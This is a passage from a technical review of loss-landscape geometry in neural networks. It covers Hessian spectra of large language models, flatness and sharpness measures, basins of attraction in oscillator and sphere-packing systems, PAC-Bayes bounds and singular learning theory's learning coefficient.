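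The Hessian of a language model with 70 billion parameters has about 5 × 10^21 entries, too many to store. Researchers instead multiply a random vector by the Hessian repeatedly, which requires only gradients. Ten multiplications yield ten representative eigenvalues, each with a weight that estimates the share of directions it stands for.

*HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) approximates the Hessian spectrum of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek with ten weighted eigenvalues, computed on a sample of news text. An eigenvalue of about 10^−6 had almost all the weight. The other nine ranged from about −72,000 to 24,000 and had a combined weight of about 4 × 10^−10, equivalent to roughly 26 of the 70 billion directions. Ten eigenvalues are a crude summary of such a spectrum, but they suggest that the region is an extremely thin pancake.

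Granziol leaves open whether the Hessian is exactly zero in most directions or only close to it, because the calculation's limited precision makes the two cases hard to distinguish. The difference greatly affects the volume. At a threshold of 0.01, an eigenvalue of 10^−6 gives a half-width of about 141, and an eigenvalue of 10^−8 gives about 1,414. A tenfold error in width in all 70 billion directions would change the volume by a factor of 10^70,000,000,000.

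The large negative eigenvalues also mean that the loss curves downward in some directions, so the model is not at a minimum for that text and the ellipsoid formula does not apply. For Pythia 12B, the negative eigenvalues disappeared when Granziol used a larger sample of the model's training data, but not when he used more text from another dataset.

In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) found large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model as well. They estimated curvature by comparing gradients a small step apart, and tested how the results depend on the step size and the amount of data. For Pythia-160M on its training data, clear outlier eigenvalues appeared with steps between 10^−4 and 10^−3, but not with 10^−5 or 10^−2. Using 30 times as much data hardly changed the spectrum.

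The narrow directions span multiple layers. When Granziol and Juarev ignored the curvature between layers in a small Qwen model, the average relative error was 94%. We therefore can't find the region's widths by measuring one layer at a time.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* looks for narrow directions by changing the weights and measuring benchmark scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, random changes with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight left the score on a safety test intact in more than 90% of directions, with 99% confidence. A short move along the most damaging direction an optimizer found destroyed every ability tested. Ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful requests gave a direction along which safety collapsed quickly but math and coding skills survived.

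These benchmark scores stay constant over a wide range and then collapse, whereas the ordinary language-model loss changes smoothly. The experiment therefore shows that sensitivity differs greatly between directions, but it does not measure the widths of a low-loss region.

### Parameters minus constraints

A simple count also predicts many flat directions. Suppose a network with N parameters outputs one number per input, and we train it with squared error on k examples. Zero loss requires k equations to hold, one for each example:

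f(xᵢ; θ) = yᵢ

Each equation normally removes one dimension, so the solutions form a curved surface, called a solution manifold, with N − k dimensions. The toy network with loss (uv − 1)² has two parameters and one example, so its solutions form a curve. The version with two hidden neurons has four parameters, so its solutions form a three-dimensional surface.

The Hessian gives the same count. At zero loss it equals

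H = (2/k) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

where gᵢ is the gradient of the network's output on example i. A direction perpendicular to all k gradients has zero curvature, so at most k eigenvalues can be positive. In the toy network at (1, 1), the only gradient is (1, 1), and the eigenvalues are 4 and 0.

The manifold can have more than N − k dimensions if some constraints are redundant. Suppose we give the toy network a second example, with input 2 and correct answer 2. N − k falls to 2 − 2 = 0, but every point on the curve uv = 1 still solves both examples. The gradients of the two constraints, (v, u) and 2(v, u), point the same way, so the second example adds no new constraint.

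For classifiers, the count can fail to guarantee any flat directions. The image classifier with 269,722 parameters has 50,000 training images and 10 outputs for each, so fixing every output would take 500,000 equations, more than the number of parameters. But low loss only requires that the correct label receive a high probability, and many different outputs satisfy that, so the low-loss region may still be wide.

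### Valleys that bend or rise unevenly

At (1, 1), the toy network's Hessian has a zero eigenvalue in the direction where u grows and v shrinks by the same amount. If each changes by s, the output is (1 + s)(1 − s) = 1 − s², and the loss is s⁴. The loss along this line reaches the threshold of 0.01 at a distance of about 0.45. The Hessian gives an infinite width in this direction, and the low-loss strip continues forever, but it bends away from the line. A straight-line measurement can therefore make a long region appear short, even in its flattest direction.

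The Hessian formula also predicts the same rise in loss on both sides of a minimum. He, Huang and Yuan (2019), in *Asymmetric Valleys*, found many directions where the two sides differ. In one direction from a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10, the slope of the loss stayed below 0.2 on one side and above 1.5 on the other at distances between 1.2 and 2.5. They tested three architectures on two datasets, with five runs each, and always found directions at least twice as steep on one side.

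They found these directions by drawing a positive number for every coordinate. Random directions with both positive and negative coordinates usually showed no asymmetry, so ordinary random probing is likely to miss it. *Exploring and Exploiting the Asymmetric Valley of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the flat side tends to lie in directions whose signs agree with those of the trained weights. A step in such a direction increases the magnitude of most weights. He and colleagues identify batch normalization as a major cause of the asymmetry.

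### The wedge model

Fort and Jastrzebski (2019), in *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, propose a model that combines wide directions with high barriers. In a space of D dimensions, they place a slab, which they call a wedge, that is infinitely long along n of the axes and thin along the other D − n. They repeat this for every possible choice of n axes. The union of these wedges is the low-loss region, and the loss at any other point is its distance to the nearest wedge. That distance is the square root of the sum of the squares of the D − n coordinates closest to zero.

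With D = 3 and n = 2, the wedges are three thin plates that meet at the origin. The points (5, 4, 0.1) and (0.1, 5, 4) each have a loss of 0.1, but they lie on different plates. Their midpoint, (2.55, 4.5, 2.05), has a loss of 2.05. If the path between them instead bends at (0, 4.5, 0), where the two plates cross, the loss never rises above 0.1.

The model also explains how a large flat region can look like a small round hole. Suppose there are a million dimensions and each wedge is thin in only 300 of them. A random step of length 100 from a point on a wedge ends about 1.7 away from the wedge, because the thin directions account for about 300 millionths of the step's squared length. This distance varies by only about 4% between random directions, so the loss appears to rise equally in all directions, although the wedge extends infinitely in 999,700 dimensions.

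Fort and Jastrzebski compared the model with small image classifiers. At a trained network they counted about 300 short directions, close to the number of dimensions a random subspace needs before training inside it works well, as the model predicts. The model also predicts about twice as many short directions where two wedges cross, and the number did rise in the middle of their low-loss paths. The two halves of a path bent in nearly perpendicular directions, as if each followed its own wedge.

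These results support the general picture, but Fort and Jastrzebski designed the model to reproduce known properties of networks. The model's low-loss region is also star-shaped about the origin, since shrinking all the coordinates toward zero never raises the loss. A real network with all its weights at zero gives the same output for every input and usually has a high loss, in which case its low-loss region can't be star-shaped about the origin.

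### Long arms in physical systems

Physicists have studied basins of attraction with similar shapes. In one common model, soft spheres push each other apart until they jam, and each jammed packing is an energy minimum with its own basin.

Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues (2016), in *Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction*, measured such basins for 32 spheres, in a 93-dimensional space. They combined random walks inside the basin, biasing some toward the packing and others away from it. Each basin had a round core, but in disordered packings most of the volume was far from it, at distances where only about 10^−30 of a sphere around the packing lay inside the basin.

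An earlier group had described such basins as "branched and threadlike", but Martiniani and colleagues point out that a cube would give similar measurements. In a million dimensions, a typical ray from the center of a cube with half-width 1 leaves it at a distance of about 190, while typical points of the cube are about 577 from the center. Because the cube is convex, a ray aimed at one of those points would stay inside until it reached the point, but random rays almost never point far enough into a corner. A gap between the two distances therefore does not prove that a region is non-convex.

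Zhang and Strogatz (2021), in *Basins with Tentacles*, studied 83 oscillators on a ring. Each oscillator has a phase, an angle that shifts under the influence of its two neighbors. In a resting state, the phases advance evenly and make q full turns around the ring. One earlier group sampled starting points from the whole space and found basin sizes proportional to e^(−kq²). Another measured the distance from each resting state to the edge of its basin, treated the basin as a cube of that size, and found sizes proportional to e^(−4|q|).

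To settle the disagreement, Zhang and Strogatz followed 1,000 random rays from each resting state to the point where they first left the basin. They also sampled up to ten million random starting points and measured the distance from each to the resting state it reached. The two sets of distances hardly overlapped, so nearly all of each basin lay beyond the edge found by the rays, and the law from whole-space sampling was the right one. Cubes based on the ray distances would fill no more than about 10^−34 of the space.

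Many rays left a basin and entered it again farther out. Zhang and Strogatz call a basin octopus-like if a random ray has a nonzero probability of doing this, and they give a reason to expect such basins in other systems. If every basin fitted inside a cube half as wide as the whole space, filling 83 dimensions would take at least 2^83 basins (about 10^25). The ring has only 41 stable resting states, so some of its basins must stretch much farther. A basin can stretch that far without having arms, since in a system with a single resting state, one basin fills the whole space.

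### A proof for oscillators on a ring

Groisman proved the octopus picture in April 2026 for a closely related model. Oscillator i has phase θᵢ and moves according to

dθᵢ/dt = f(θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ) + f(θᵢ₋₁ − θᵢ)

The pull f grows with the phase difference up to π, or half a turn. The sine pull used by Zhang and Strogatz weakens beyond a quarter turn, so the theorems do not cover it. The motion is steepest descent on an energy that sums a convex function of the phase difference over all pairs of neighbors.

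The proof depends on the winding number, the number of turns the phases make around the ring. If a phase difference reached π, it would be at least as large as the differences on either side, and they would reduce it. No difference can cross π, so the winding number never changes. Each winding number has one resting state, whose basin is all starting points with that winding number, except for a set of zero volume.

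The volumes now follow from probability theory. At a random starting point for n oscillators, all the phase differences except the last are independent random angles. The last is determined by the others, because the differences around the ring must add up to a multiple of 2π. The sum of the independent differences is approximately normal, so the basin with winding number q fills about √(6/(πn)) e^(−6q²/n) of the space.

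The table gives results for the synchronized state, where all phases are equal, in a ring of a million oscillators. The formulas for the volume and the two typical distances hold in the limit of large n.

| Quantity | Formula | Value for n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the space inside the basin | √(6/(πn)) | 0.14% |
| Radius of the largest ball inside the basin, centered on the resting state | π/√2 | 2.2 |
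| Distance at which a typical ray first leaves the basin | (π/2)√(n/ln n) | 423 |
| Distance from the resting state to a typical point of the basin | π√(n/3) | 1,814 |

The largest ball is small because moving two neighbors in opposite directions soon makes their phases differ by π. A random ray spreads its length over all the oscillators, so it extends much farther before any two neighbors differ by π. At a typical point of the basin, each phase differs from its resting value by a random angle of up to π in either direction, which gives the distance of 1,814.

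Probing along straight lines and stopping at the first exit misses nearly all of the basin. The basin fills 0.14% of the space, while even a full ball of radius 423 would fill at most about one part in 10^556,000 of it.

Almost every ray keeps leaving and re-entering the basin, and in the long run it spends 0.14% of its length inside. But Groisman notes that an endless ray would keep re-entering the same region under almost any division of the space, because phases wrap around after a full turn. He therefore also examined the shortest straight segment from the resting state to a random point, along which no phase moves more than half a turn. With a million oscillators, such a segment crosses about 250,000 basin boundaries.

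Groisman describes the region around the resting state as not star-shaped, but this depends on which straight lines we allow. Four oscillators with phases 0°, 144°, 288° and 126° are in the basin of the synchronized state. The shortest straight route from that state turns the third oscillator back by 72°, and it is outside the basin between 83% and 91% of the way. Another straight route turns the third oscillator forward by 288°. Neighbors never differ by more than 162° on this route, so it stays inside the basin.

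A longer route of this kind reaches every point of the basin. If we unroll the phases so that they no longer wrap, the basin is convex but extremely elongated. With a million oscillators, the root-mean-square distance to its points is about 520,000. Its longest directions are those in which neighboring oscillators move almost together, and random rays practically never point that way. The unrolled basin is a filament, and rays miss its volume because its widths are unequal, even though nothing blocks the straight lines to its points.

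### Optimizers that find the wrong basin

Mapping a basin requires finding which minimum each starting point leads to, and common methods often identify the wrong one. Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2024), in *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, compared two popular optimizers, FIRE and L-BFGS, with an accurate solver for steepest descent. For soft disks in two dimensions, the optimizers' accuracy fell exponentially with the number of disks. Beyond about 64 disks, they almost never reached the right minimum.

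In two-dimensional slices through the space for 128 disks, the optimizers mislabeled every pixel and made the basins look like scattered fragments. The accurate solver showed smooth basins with a definite length scale, so the apparently fractal edges came from the optimizers. The basins still had long arms, which were thicker than the corners of a cube.

FIRE also overestimated the volumes of the basins tested, because its momentum can carry a trajectory over a ridge into a neighboring basin. Suryadevara and colleagues say this casts doubt on some earlier results on basin geometry, including those of Martiniani and colleagues. The optimizers were reliable only for starting points close to a minimum.

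They also advise caution about claims that basins in machine learning are fractal. Network training uses finite steps and often momentum, so a map of where training runs end depends on the optimizer as well as the loss. Such a map can correctly predict where that training method ends up but still misrepresent the basins of steepest descent.

### From oscillator basins to low-loss regions

The results on spheres and oscillators concern basins of attraction in physical systems, not low-loss regions of neural networks. Even in Groisman's model, basins and low-energy regions have different shapes. If the pull f equals the phase difference, the energy is half the sum of the squared differences. When the energy is below π²/2, no difference can reach π, so the low-energy region consists of separate ellipsoids in the unrolled phases, one around each resting state with low enough energy. A basin with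 arms that wrap around the whole space can therefore surround a simple convex low-energy region.

To measure how much of a network's low-loss region is hidden from the anchor, researchers would need to sample points uniformly from the whole region and count how many connect to the anchor by a straight low-loss segment. Annesi and colleagues calculated the equivalent for the perceptron and found that a typical solution has almost no such connections to other typical solutions. No comparable result exists here for deep networks.

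One could draw the points with random walks like those of Martiniani and colleagues. Checking whether a network is in a low-loss region takes one evaluation of the loss, whereas checking whether it is in a basin of attraction takes a full descent. But a walk may take impractically long to pass through narrow connections, and it can never reach a disconnected piece of the region.

The hidden share may also depend on how researchers measure volume. The oscillators' space has finite volume, so a uniform distribution works. A network's weight space is unbounded, so researchers need another distribution, such as the one used to initialize the weights.

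Zhang and Strogatz's counting argument does not automatically apply to neural networks either. It requires a bounded space and a number of minima that grows more slowly than exponentially with dimension. In a neural network, the number of minima can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, and that many basins would be enough to fill the space without any having long arms.

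## Flatness measured by curvature

Sampling a whole low-loss region takes a lot of computation, so most measures of flatness use the Hessian at a single point, the trained network's parameters. These measures approximate the region as an ellipsoid and reduce its many widths to one number.

### Three ways to summarize an ellipsoid

Suppose all the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_N of the Hessian H are positive, and the loss threshold is ε above the minimum. The ellipsoid then has half-widths of √(2ε/λᵢ). The largest eigenvalue gives the narrowest of these. The trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, gives the typical distance at which a random straight line leaves the ellipsoid, about √(2εN / tr H). The determinant, which is their product, gives the volume:

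V = V_N (2ε)^(N/2) / √(det H)

where V_N is the volume of an N-dimensional ball of radius 1.

These measures can disagree enormously. The 100-dimensional pancake and filament described earlier have the same largest eigenvalue, but the filament's trace is 19 times the pancake's, and the pancake's volume is 10^270 times the filament's. The trace depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues, whereas halving any eigenvalue, large or small, changes the volume by the same factor. Researchers often use the trace because they can estimate it from the curvature in a few random directions, while the determinant requires the whole spectrum.

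### The constant added to flat directions

A single zero eigenvalue makes the determinant zero and the volume infinite, and trained networks have many eigenvalues at or near zero. The usual remedy is to add a constant c to every eigenvalue, which replaces det H with det(H + cI), where I is the identity matrix. Weight decay partly justifies this, because a penalty of (c/2)‖θ‖² on the weights adds c to each eigenvalue.

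But the constant c can then determine which network's region is larger. Suppose network A has 1,000 directions with curvature 10,000, network B has 2,000 directions with curvature 1, and all their other directions are flat. The formula makes B's region about 10^500 times larger than A's when c = 0.001, but about 10^500 times smaller when c = 0.00001. The order reverses because reducing c a hundredfold makes every flat direction ten times wider, and A has 1,000 more flat directions than B.

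### Rescaling weights without changing the function

The toy network with loss (uv − 1)² shows what the ellipsoid gets wrong. At any point on the zero-loss curve uv = 1, the Hessian is

H = [2v², 2; 2, 2u²]

The Hessian's determinant is 4u²v² − 4 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero and the other equals the trace, 2(u² + v²). This gives the earlier figures of 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), two points that represent the same function.

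At a threshold of 0.01, both points lie in the same curved low-loss band with positive u, which runs from v = 0.9/u to v = 1.1/u. The band's area between u = 1 and u = R is 0.2 ln R, which grows without limit as R increases.

With c = 0.01, the formula gives an area of 0.31 at (1, 1) and 0.044 at (10, 0.1). With c = 0.0001, both areas are ten times larger. The ellipse around (1, 1) then misses nearly all of the band and extends far outside it, to (11, −9), where the loss is 10,000.

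In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) turned this kind of example into a general objection to measuring flatness by curvature. Rescaling two neighboring layers of a ReLU network by α and 1/α leaves the function unchanged, but divides the curvature along the first layer's weights by α² and multiplies it along the second layer's by α². Any minimum with a nonzero Hessian therefore has a copy that computes the same function but has as large a trace and top eigenvalue as we like. In deeper networks, the same rescaling can enlarge many eigenvalues at once.

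Measuring flatness by the true volume of the connected low-loss region around a minimum doesn't help. Dinh and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this volume is infinite for any minimum where neither layer's weights are all zero, so all such minima count as equally flat.

Their objection also applies to the highest loss within a fixed distance of the network, a measure that does not use the Hessian. In the toy model, a step of length 0.1 from (1, 1) raises the loss to at most about 0.021. A step of the same length from (10, 0.1) can reach (10, 0), where the loss is 1.

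The objection proves that raw curvature cannot determine how well a network generalizes, but not that ordinary training produces badly unbalanced networks. In the toy model, small-step gradient descent preserves u² − v², so a run that starts with small weights ends near a balanced point, where the curvature is lowest. Gradient descent with step size η also cannot settle at a minimum whose largest Hessian eigenvalue exceeds 2/η, so with a step size of 0.1 it can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1).

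### Measures that allow for symmetry

Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, is one reply to the objection. It changes each weight in proportion to the weight's size. If u changes by a fraction a and v by a fraction b, the toy network's loss becomes (a + b + ab)² wherever we start on the zero-loss curve, so all the equivalent networks get the same score.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, point out a remaining problem with classifiers. Once a network labels every training example correctly, enlarging its last-layer weights makes it more confident and moves both its loss and its adaptive sharpness toward zero, without changing its predicted labels. Dividing the outputs by their spread fixes this.

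Adaptive sharpness also does not account for all the symmetries of transformers, such as the invertible transformations inside attention heads. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) treats all weight settings related by such a symmetry as one point. In the toy model, the only coordinate left would be the product uv. The space of these combined points is curved, so the paper's measure, geodesic sharpness, perturbs the weights along the shortest paths in that space instead of along straight lines in weight space. Geodesic sharpness reduces to adaptive sharpness if the curvature is ignored.

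Another measure, relative flatness, combines the curvature with the size of the weights, usually in the last layer. Approximating it can bring back the symmetry problem. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows this for an easy-to-compute upper bound that grows with the squared size of the last layer's weights. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the class scores equally and leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, but it can make the bound arbitrarily large. Even the common convention of setting one class's weights to zero doubles the bound on average, compared with centering the weights on their mean. Opazo recommends centering the weights before computing the bound.

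*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) used the bound as a training penalty to study the role of flatness in grokking. Opazo found that the penalty can push two equivalent networks toward different predictions, so we can't attribute its effect on generalization to the flatness of the function alone. In long CIFAR-10 runs, the penalty strongly and reversibly suppressed generalization, but the evidence that it specifically delays generalization after memorization was less consistent.

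Opazo also gives an example where a published formula fails because it uses only curvature and the slope is not zero. Three training examples all have input 1, and two are labeled 1 and the third 0. The best classifier gives label 1 a probability of ⅔. The slopes of the three losses then average to zero, but none of them is zero. Changing the input of an example labeled 1 from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.0023, more than 210 times the limit given by the formula.

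### How well sharpness predicts generalization

Much of the modern interest in flatness comes from a comparison of batch sizes, the number of examples used to estimate each training step. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks both with batches of 256 examples and with batches of a tenth of the training data. They measured sharpness by the highest loss they could find in a small box around the trained network. The large-batch networks were 9 to 220 times sharper, and their test accuracy was 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points lower. The loss around these networks rose steeply only in a small subspace, about 5% of the whole space in their example.

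Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, showed that comparisons of flatness can depend on the size of the weights. They trained one VGG-9 classifier with batches of 128 and another with batches of 8,192, then plotted the loss along the line between the two networks' weights. Without weight decay, the large-batch network looked sharper. With weight decay, the small-batch network looked sharper, although it still generalized better. Training with small batches makes more updates per pass through the data, so weight decay shrinks the weights further, and a step of fixed length changes smaller weights by a larger proportion. With batch normalization, the overall scale of these weights doesn't affect the function the network computes.

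Filter normalization takes a random direction and rescales the part belonging to each filter (one unit's incoming weights) to the length of that filter. In the corrected plots, large-batch networks, which had higher test error, again looked sharper, though not dramatically.

Large-batch training also uses fewer updates. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations*, a 2021 survey, describes later work that attributed the generalization gap to this difference and eliminated the gap by adjusting the number of updates. The original comparison therefore can't establish that sharpness caused the gap.

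Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness more broadly. They measured the rank correlation between sharpness and test error, which is 1 if the sharper network always does worse and −1 if it always does better. For 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, the correlation was near zero or negative. For 50 of the fine-tuned BERT copies discussed earlier, it never exceeded 0.04, even on the word-overlap pairs, where the copies differ widely. In 72 ImageNet classifiers fine-tuned from CLIP, an image-and-text model, flatter networks consistently did worse on unusual images, such as sketches.

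They also trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 image transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images), sharper networks tended to generalize worse. But across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 for one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 for another. Sharpness correlated more consistently with the learning rate than with generalization, and a high learning rate helps generalization in some settings and hurts it in others.

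Da Silva and colleagues then tested whether the missing symmetries explained the weak results. The table gives rank correlations with the generalization gap, the difference between test and training error. Geodesic sharpness has two versions, which measure distance differently.

| Networks | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic sharpness, first version | Geodesic sharpness, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
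| 50 diagonal networks, synthetic data | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| 72 CLIP models, ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| 35 BERT models, MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Accounting for more symmetries strengthened every correlation between sharpness and generalization, so measurement was part of the problem. But the sign of the correlation still depends on the task, since the flattest BERT models generalize best, whereas with CLIP the sharpest models do. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how useful the measure is for predicting generalization, because we would need to know the sign in advance.

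Diagonal networks suggest why no single measure works everywhere. They extend the toy model to many inputs, each with its own effective weight βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, one form of adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the |βᵢ| and another equals their maximum. The sum is a good guide when the correct answer depends on only a few inputs, and the maximum is more suitable when the answer depends on most of them. Both forms respect the rescaling symmetry, so choosing between them requires knowledge of the data.

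Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) challenge the preference for flat minima most directly in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from ten matched sets of starting weights, with and without common methods for improving generalization. One of these methods, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), looks for a small change in the weights that raises the loss, then adjusts the network to lower the loss at those changed weights. A higher relative-flatness score means a sharper minimum.

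| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Relative-flatness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 89 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 4,971 |

The flattest networks generalize worst, but the two networks with the highest sharpness scores fit the original training images less closely. With the usual classification loss, curvature in the last layer approaches zero as the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1, so the baseline may look flat partly because it is very confident. Among the four methods with 100% training accuracy, test accuracy still rises with sharpness, but their sharpness scores differ by a factor of less than three.

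Mason-Williams and colleagues avoided the difference in accuracy with a simpler experiment. They trained small networks to separate two rings of points, then moved the rings closer together. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but sharpness increased as the gap between the rings narrowed. Randomizing the labels instead made the networks much sharper and generally lowered their test accuracy. A sharp minimum can therefore reflect either memorized noise or a task that needs a precise boundary. This may be relevant to Fan and colleagues' suggestion that networks trained on large datasets sit in sharp minima of the loss on smaller datasets.

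The success of SAM doesn't prove that flatness explains generalization either. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) studies two-layer ReLU networks in several settings. In one, flatness provably implies generalization. In another, some of the flattest networks fail to generalize, and so do networks trained to minimize sharpness. In a third, some of the flattest networks fail to generalize, but sharpness-minimizing training still finds ones that do, so something other than flatness must explain its success.

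### PAC-Bayes bounds and Gaussian neighborhoods

PAC-Bayes theory provides a rigorous link between flatness and generalization. It concerns the average loss of networks drawn from a distribution Q, which we may choose after training. We must fix another distribution, the prior P, before seeing the training data. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every Q satisfies

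test loss(Q) ≤ training loss(Q) + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)]

The KL divergence is large when Q concentrates on a small set of networks that have low probability under the prior. In a flat region, Q can spread out without raising the training loss much, which lowers the KL term and tightens the bound.

The ellipsoid enters when researchers choose Q to be a Gaussian around the trained weights θ₀, because the surfaces of equal probability density are ellipsoids. If Q has covariance matrix Σ, the Hessian formula gives an average training loss of L(θ₀) + ½ tr(HΣ). Suppose the prior is a Gaussian centered at zero with standard deviation s in every direction. Minimizing the average loss plus KL/β, where β sets the trade-off, gives

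Σ⁻¹ = β(H + cI), with c = 1/(βs²)

This is the ellipsoid from the repaired volume formula, but here the prior and the trade-off determine the added constant.

The KL term also includes a penalty on large weights, ‖θ₀‖²/(2s²). *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) notes that rescalings that reduce sharpness often increase the size of the weights, so a bound that includes both is harder to manipulate than sharpness alone. For example, multiplying the weights before a normalization layer by 10 divides their curvature by 100 but multiplies their squared size by 100.

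The bound holds for every Q, but a poorly shaped Q can make it too loose to be useful. If Q were the prior restricted to exactly the low-loss region, the KL divergence would be the negative logarithm of the region's prior probability. Restricting it to only part of the region, such as the part visible from the anchor, makes the divergence larger. If Q is ten times too narrow in each of a million flat directions, the KL divergence increases by about 2.3 million. With 50,000 training examples, this adds 23 under the square root, so the bound exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee.

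The guarantee fails if we replace the true average training loss with the Hessian's estimate of it. In the toy model, a Gaussian centered at (1, 1), very narrow across the band and with a standard deviation of 0.34 in the flat direction, has an average loss of about 0.01. Increasing that standard deviation to 10 raises the average loss to about 7,500, but the Hessian formula still predicts almost no increase.

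## How volume grows with the loss threshold

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed in the 2000s, describes how quickly the volume of a low-loss region shrinks as the loss threshold falls to zero. Unlike the Hessian formula, it does not assume that the region is an ellipsoid.

### The volume law

Let V(c) be the volume of the parameter settings near a minimum whose loss is less than c above the minimum. For an ellipsoid in N dimensions, V(c) is proportional to c^(N/2). The general law allows a smaller exponent and a logarithmic factor:

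V(c) ≈ k c^λ (log 1/c)^(m − 1) as c → 0

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and k is a constant. The law holds for any analytic loss, meaning one that equals its Taylor series near every point. ReLU has a corner at zero, so the law does not automatically cover ReLU networks.

If the Hessian has full rank, λ is N/2 and m is 1, but λ is smaller if the minimum is degenerate. When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each direction, λ is the sum of their exponents. A direction u contributes ½ if the loss rises as u², ¼ if it rises as u⁴, and nothing if it does not rise. In the toy network with loss (uv − 1)², the strip around the zero-loss curve has a width proportional to √c, so λ is ½, although N/2 is 1.

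Halving a small loss threshold divides the volume by about 2^λ, so specifying a point in the region takes about λ more bits.

### Two losses on a square

Suppose x and y both lie between −1 and 1. For the loss x² + y² and a threshold 0 < c ≤ 1, the region where the loss is at most c is a disc of radius √c and area πc.

The loss x²y² is that of the toy network when the correct answer is 0 instead of 1. Its low-loss region contains the points where |xy| is less than s = √c. In the quarter of the square where x and y are positive, the part with x below s has area s. For larger x, y can go up to s/x, which adds

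∫ₛ¹ (s/x) dx = s log(1/s)

Multiplying by four gives a total area of 4√c (1 + ½ log(1/c)), so λ is ½ and m is 2.

| Threshold c | Area for x² + y² | Area for x²y² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.032 |

At a threshold of 0.0001, the region for x²y² is more than 700 times larger. The Hessian formula gives no useful answer for this function because all its second derivatives are zero at the origin. The logarithm also makes the exponent hard to measure. Between the last two rows, the area for x²y² falls by a factor of 7.1, which would suggest an exponent of 0.43 instead of ½.

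The region for x²y² is a cross with arms that narrow toward their tips. It is star-shaped from the center, because |xy| never falls along a straight line out from the origin, but it is not star-shaped from a point out on one arm. At c = 0.0001, the part visible from the tip at (1, 0) has an area of 0.094, or 42% of the cross. The visible area is proportional to √c, without the logarithmic factor in the area of the whole cross, so the visible share keeps falling as c shrinks, to 19% at c = 10^−10. Both areas have the same exponent, so the hidden share can't be determined from λ.

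### Calculating the exponent exactly

For a loss of the form x^(2a) y^(2b), λ is the smaller of 1/(2a) and 1/(2b). For x²y⁴ it is ¼. A change of variables can turn other analytic losses into such products, at least locally. This follows from resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964.

A change of variables also stretches or shrinks volumes. If the loss behaves like u^(2k) and the volume factor like |u|^h, the exponent for u is (h + 1)/(2k). For example, substituting x = u and y = uv turns the loss x² + y² into u²(1 + v²), with a volume factor of |u|. Here k = 1 and h = 1, so the exponent is 1, which matches how the disc's area grows with the loss threshold.

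Finding a suitable change of variables is usually intractable for a neural network. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) lists the main models with exact answers, including some mixture models, Boltzmann machines and networks with three layers. Of these, deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn, are the most useful for testing.

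Suppose a deep linear network has ten layers of 100 by 100 weights and must reproduce an invertible matrix. It has 100,000 parameters, so N/2 is 50,000. But zero loss only requires the product of the layers to equal the target matrix, which gives 10,000 equations. Each equation adds ½ to λ, so λ is 5,000, the same as for a single layer.

### Why a smaller exponent can win

In Bayesian learning, we start with a prior distribution over parameter settings and reweight it by how well each setting fits n examples. The total weight of the settings near a minimum is about e^(−F), where

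F ≈ nL + λ log n

and L is the loss at the minimum. A region with a smaller λ can therefore outweigh one with a lower loss.

Suppose region A has a loss 0.001 lower than region B's, but a learning coefficient 100 higher. With 100,000 examples, A's lower loss adds 100 to its log posterior weight relative to B's, but its higher coefficient subtracts about 1,150, so B has far more weight. A overtakes B at about 1.4 million examples. This result applies to Bayesian learning. Lau, Furman and colleagues suspect in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) that something similar holds for SGD, but they do not prove it.

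### The local learning coefficient

Watanabe's coefficient describes the whole parameter space. Lau and colleagues define a local version for a single minimum w\*. They draw a small ball around w\* in which no point has lower loss, and apply the volume law inside it. The loss here is averaged over all possible data, not just the training examples.

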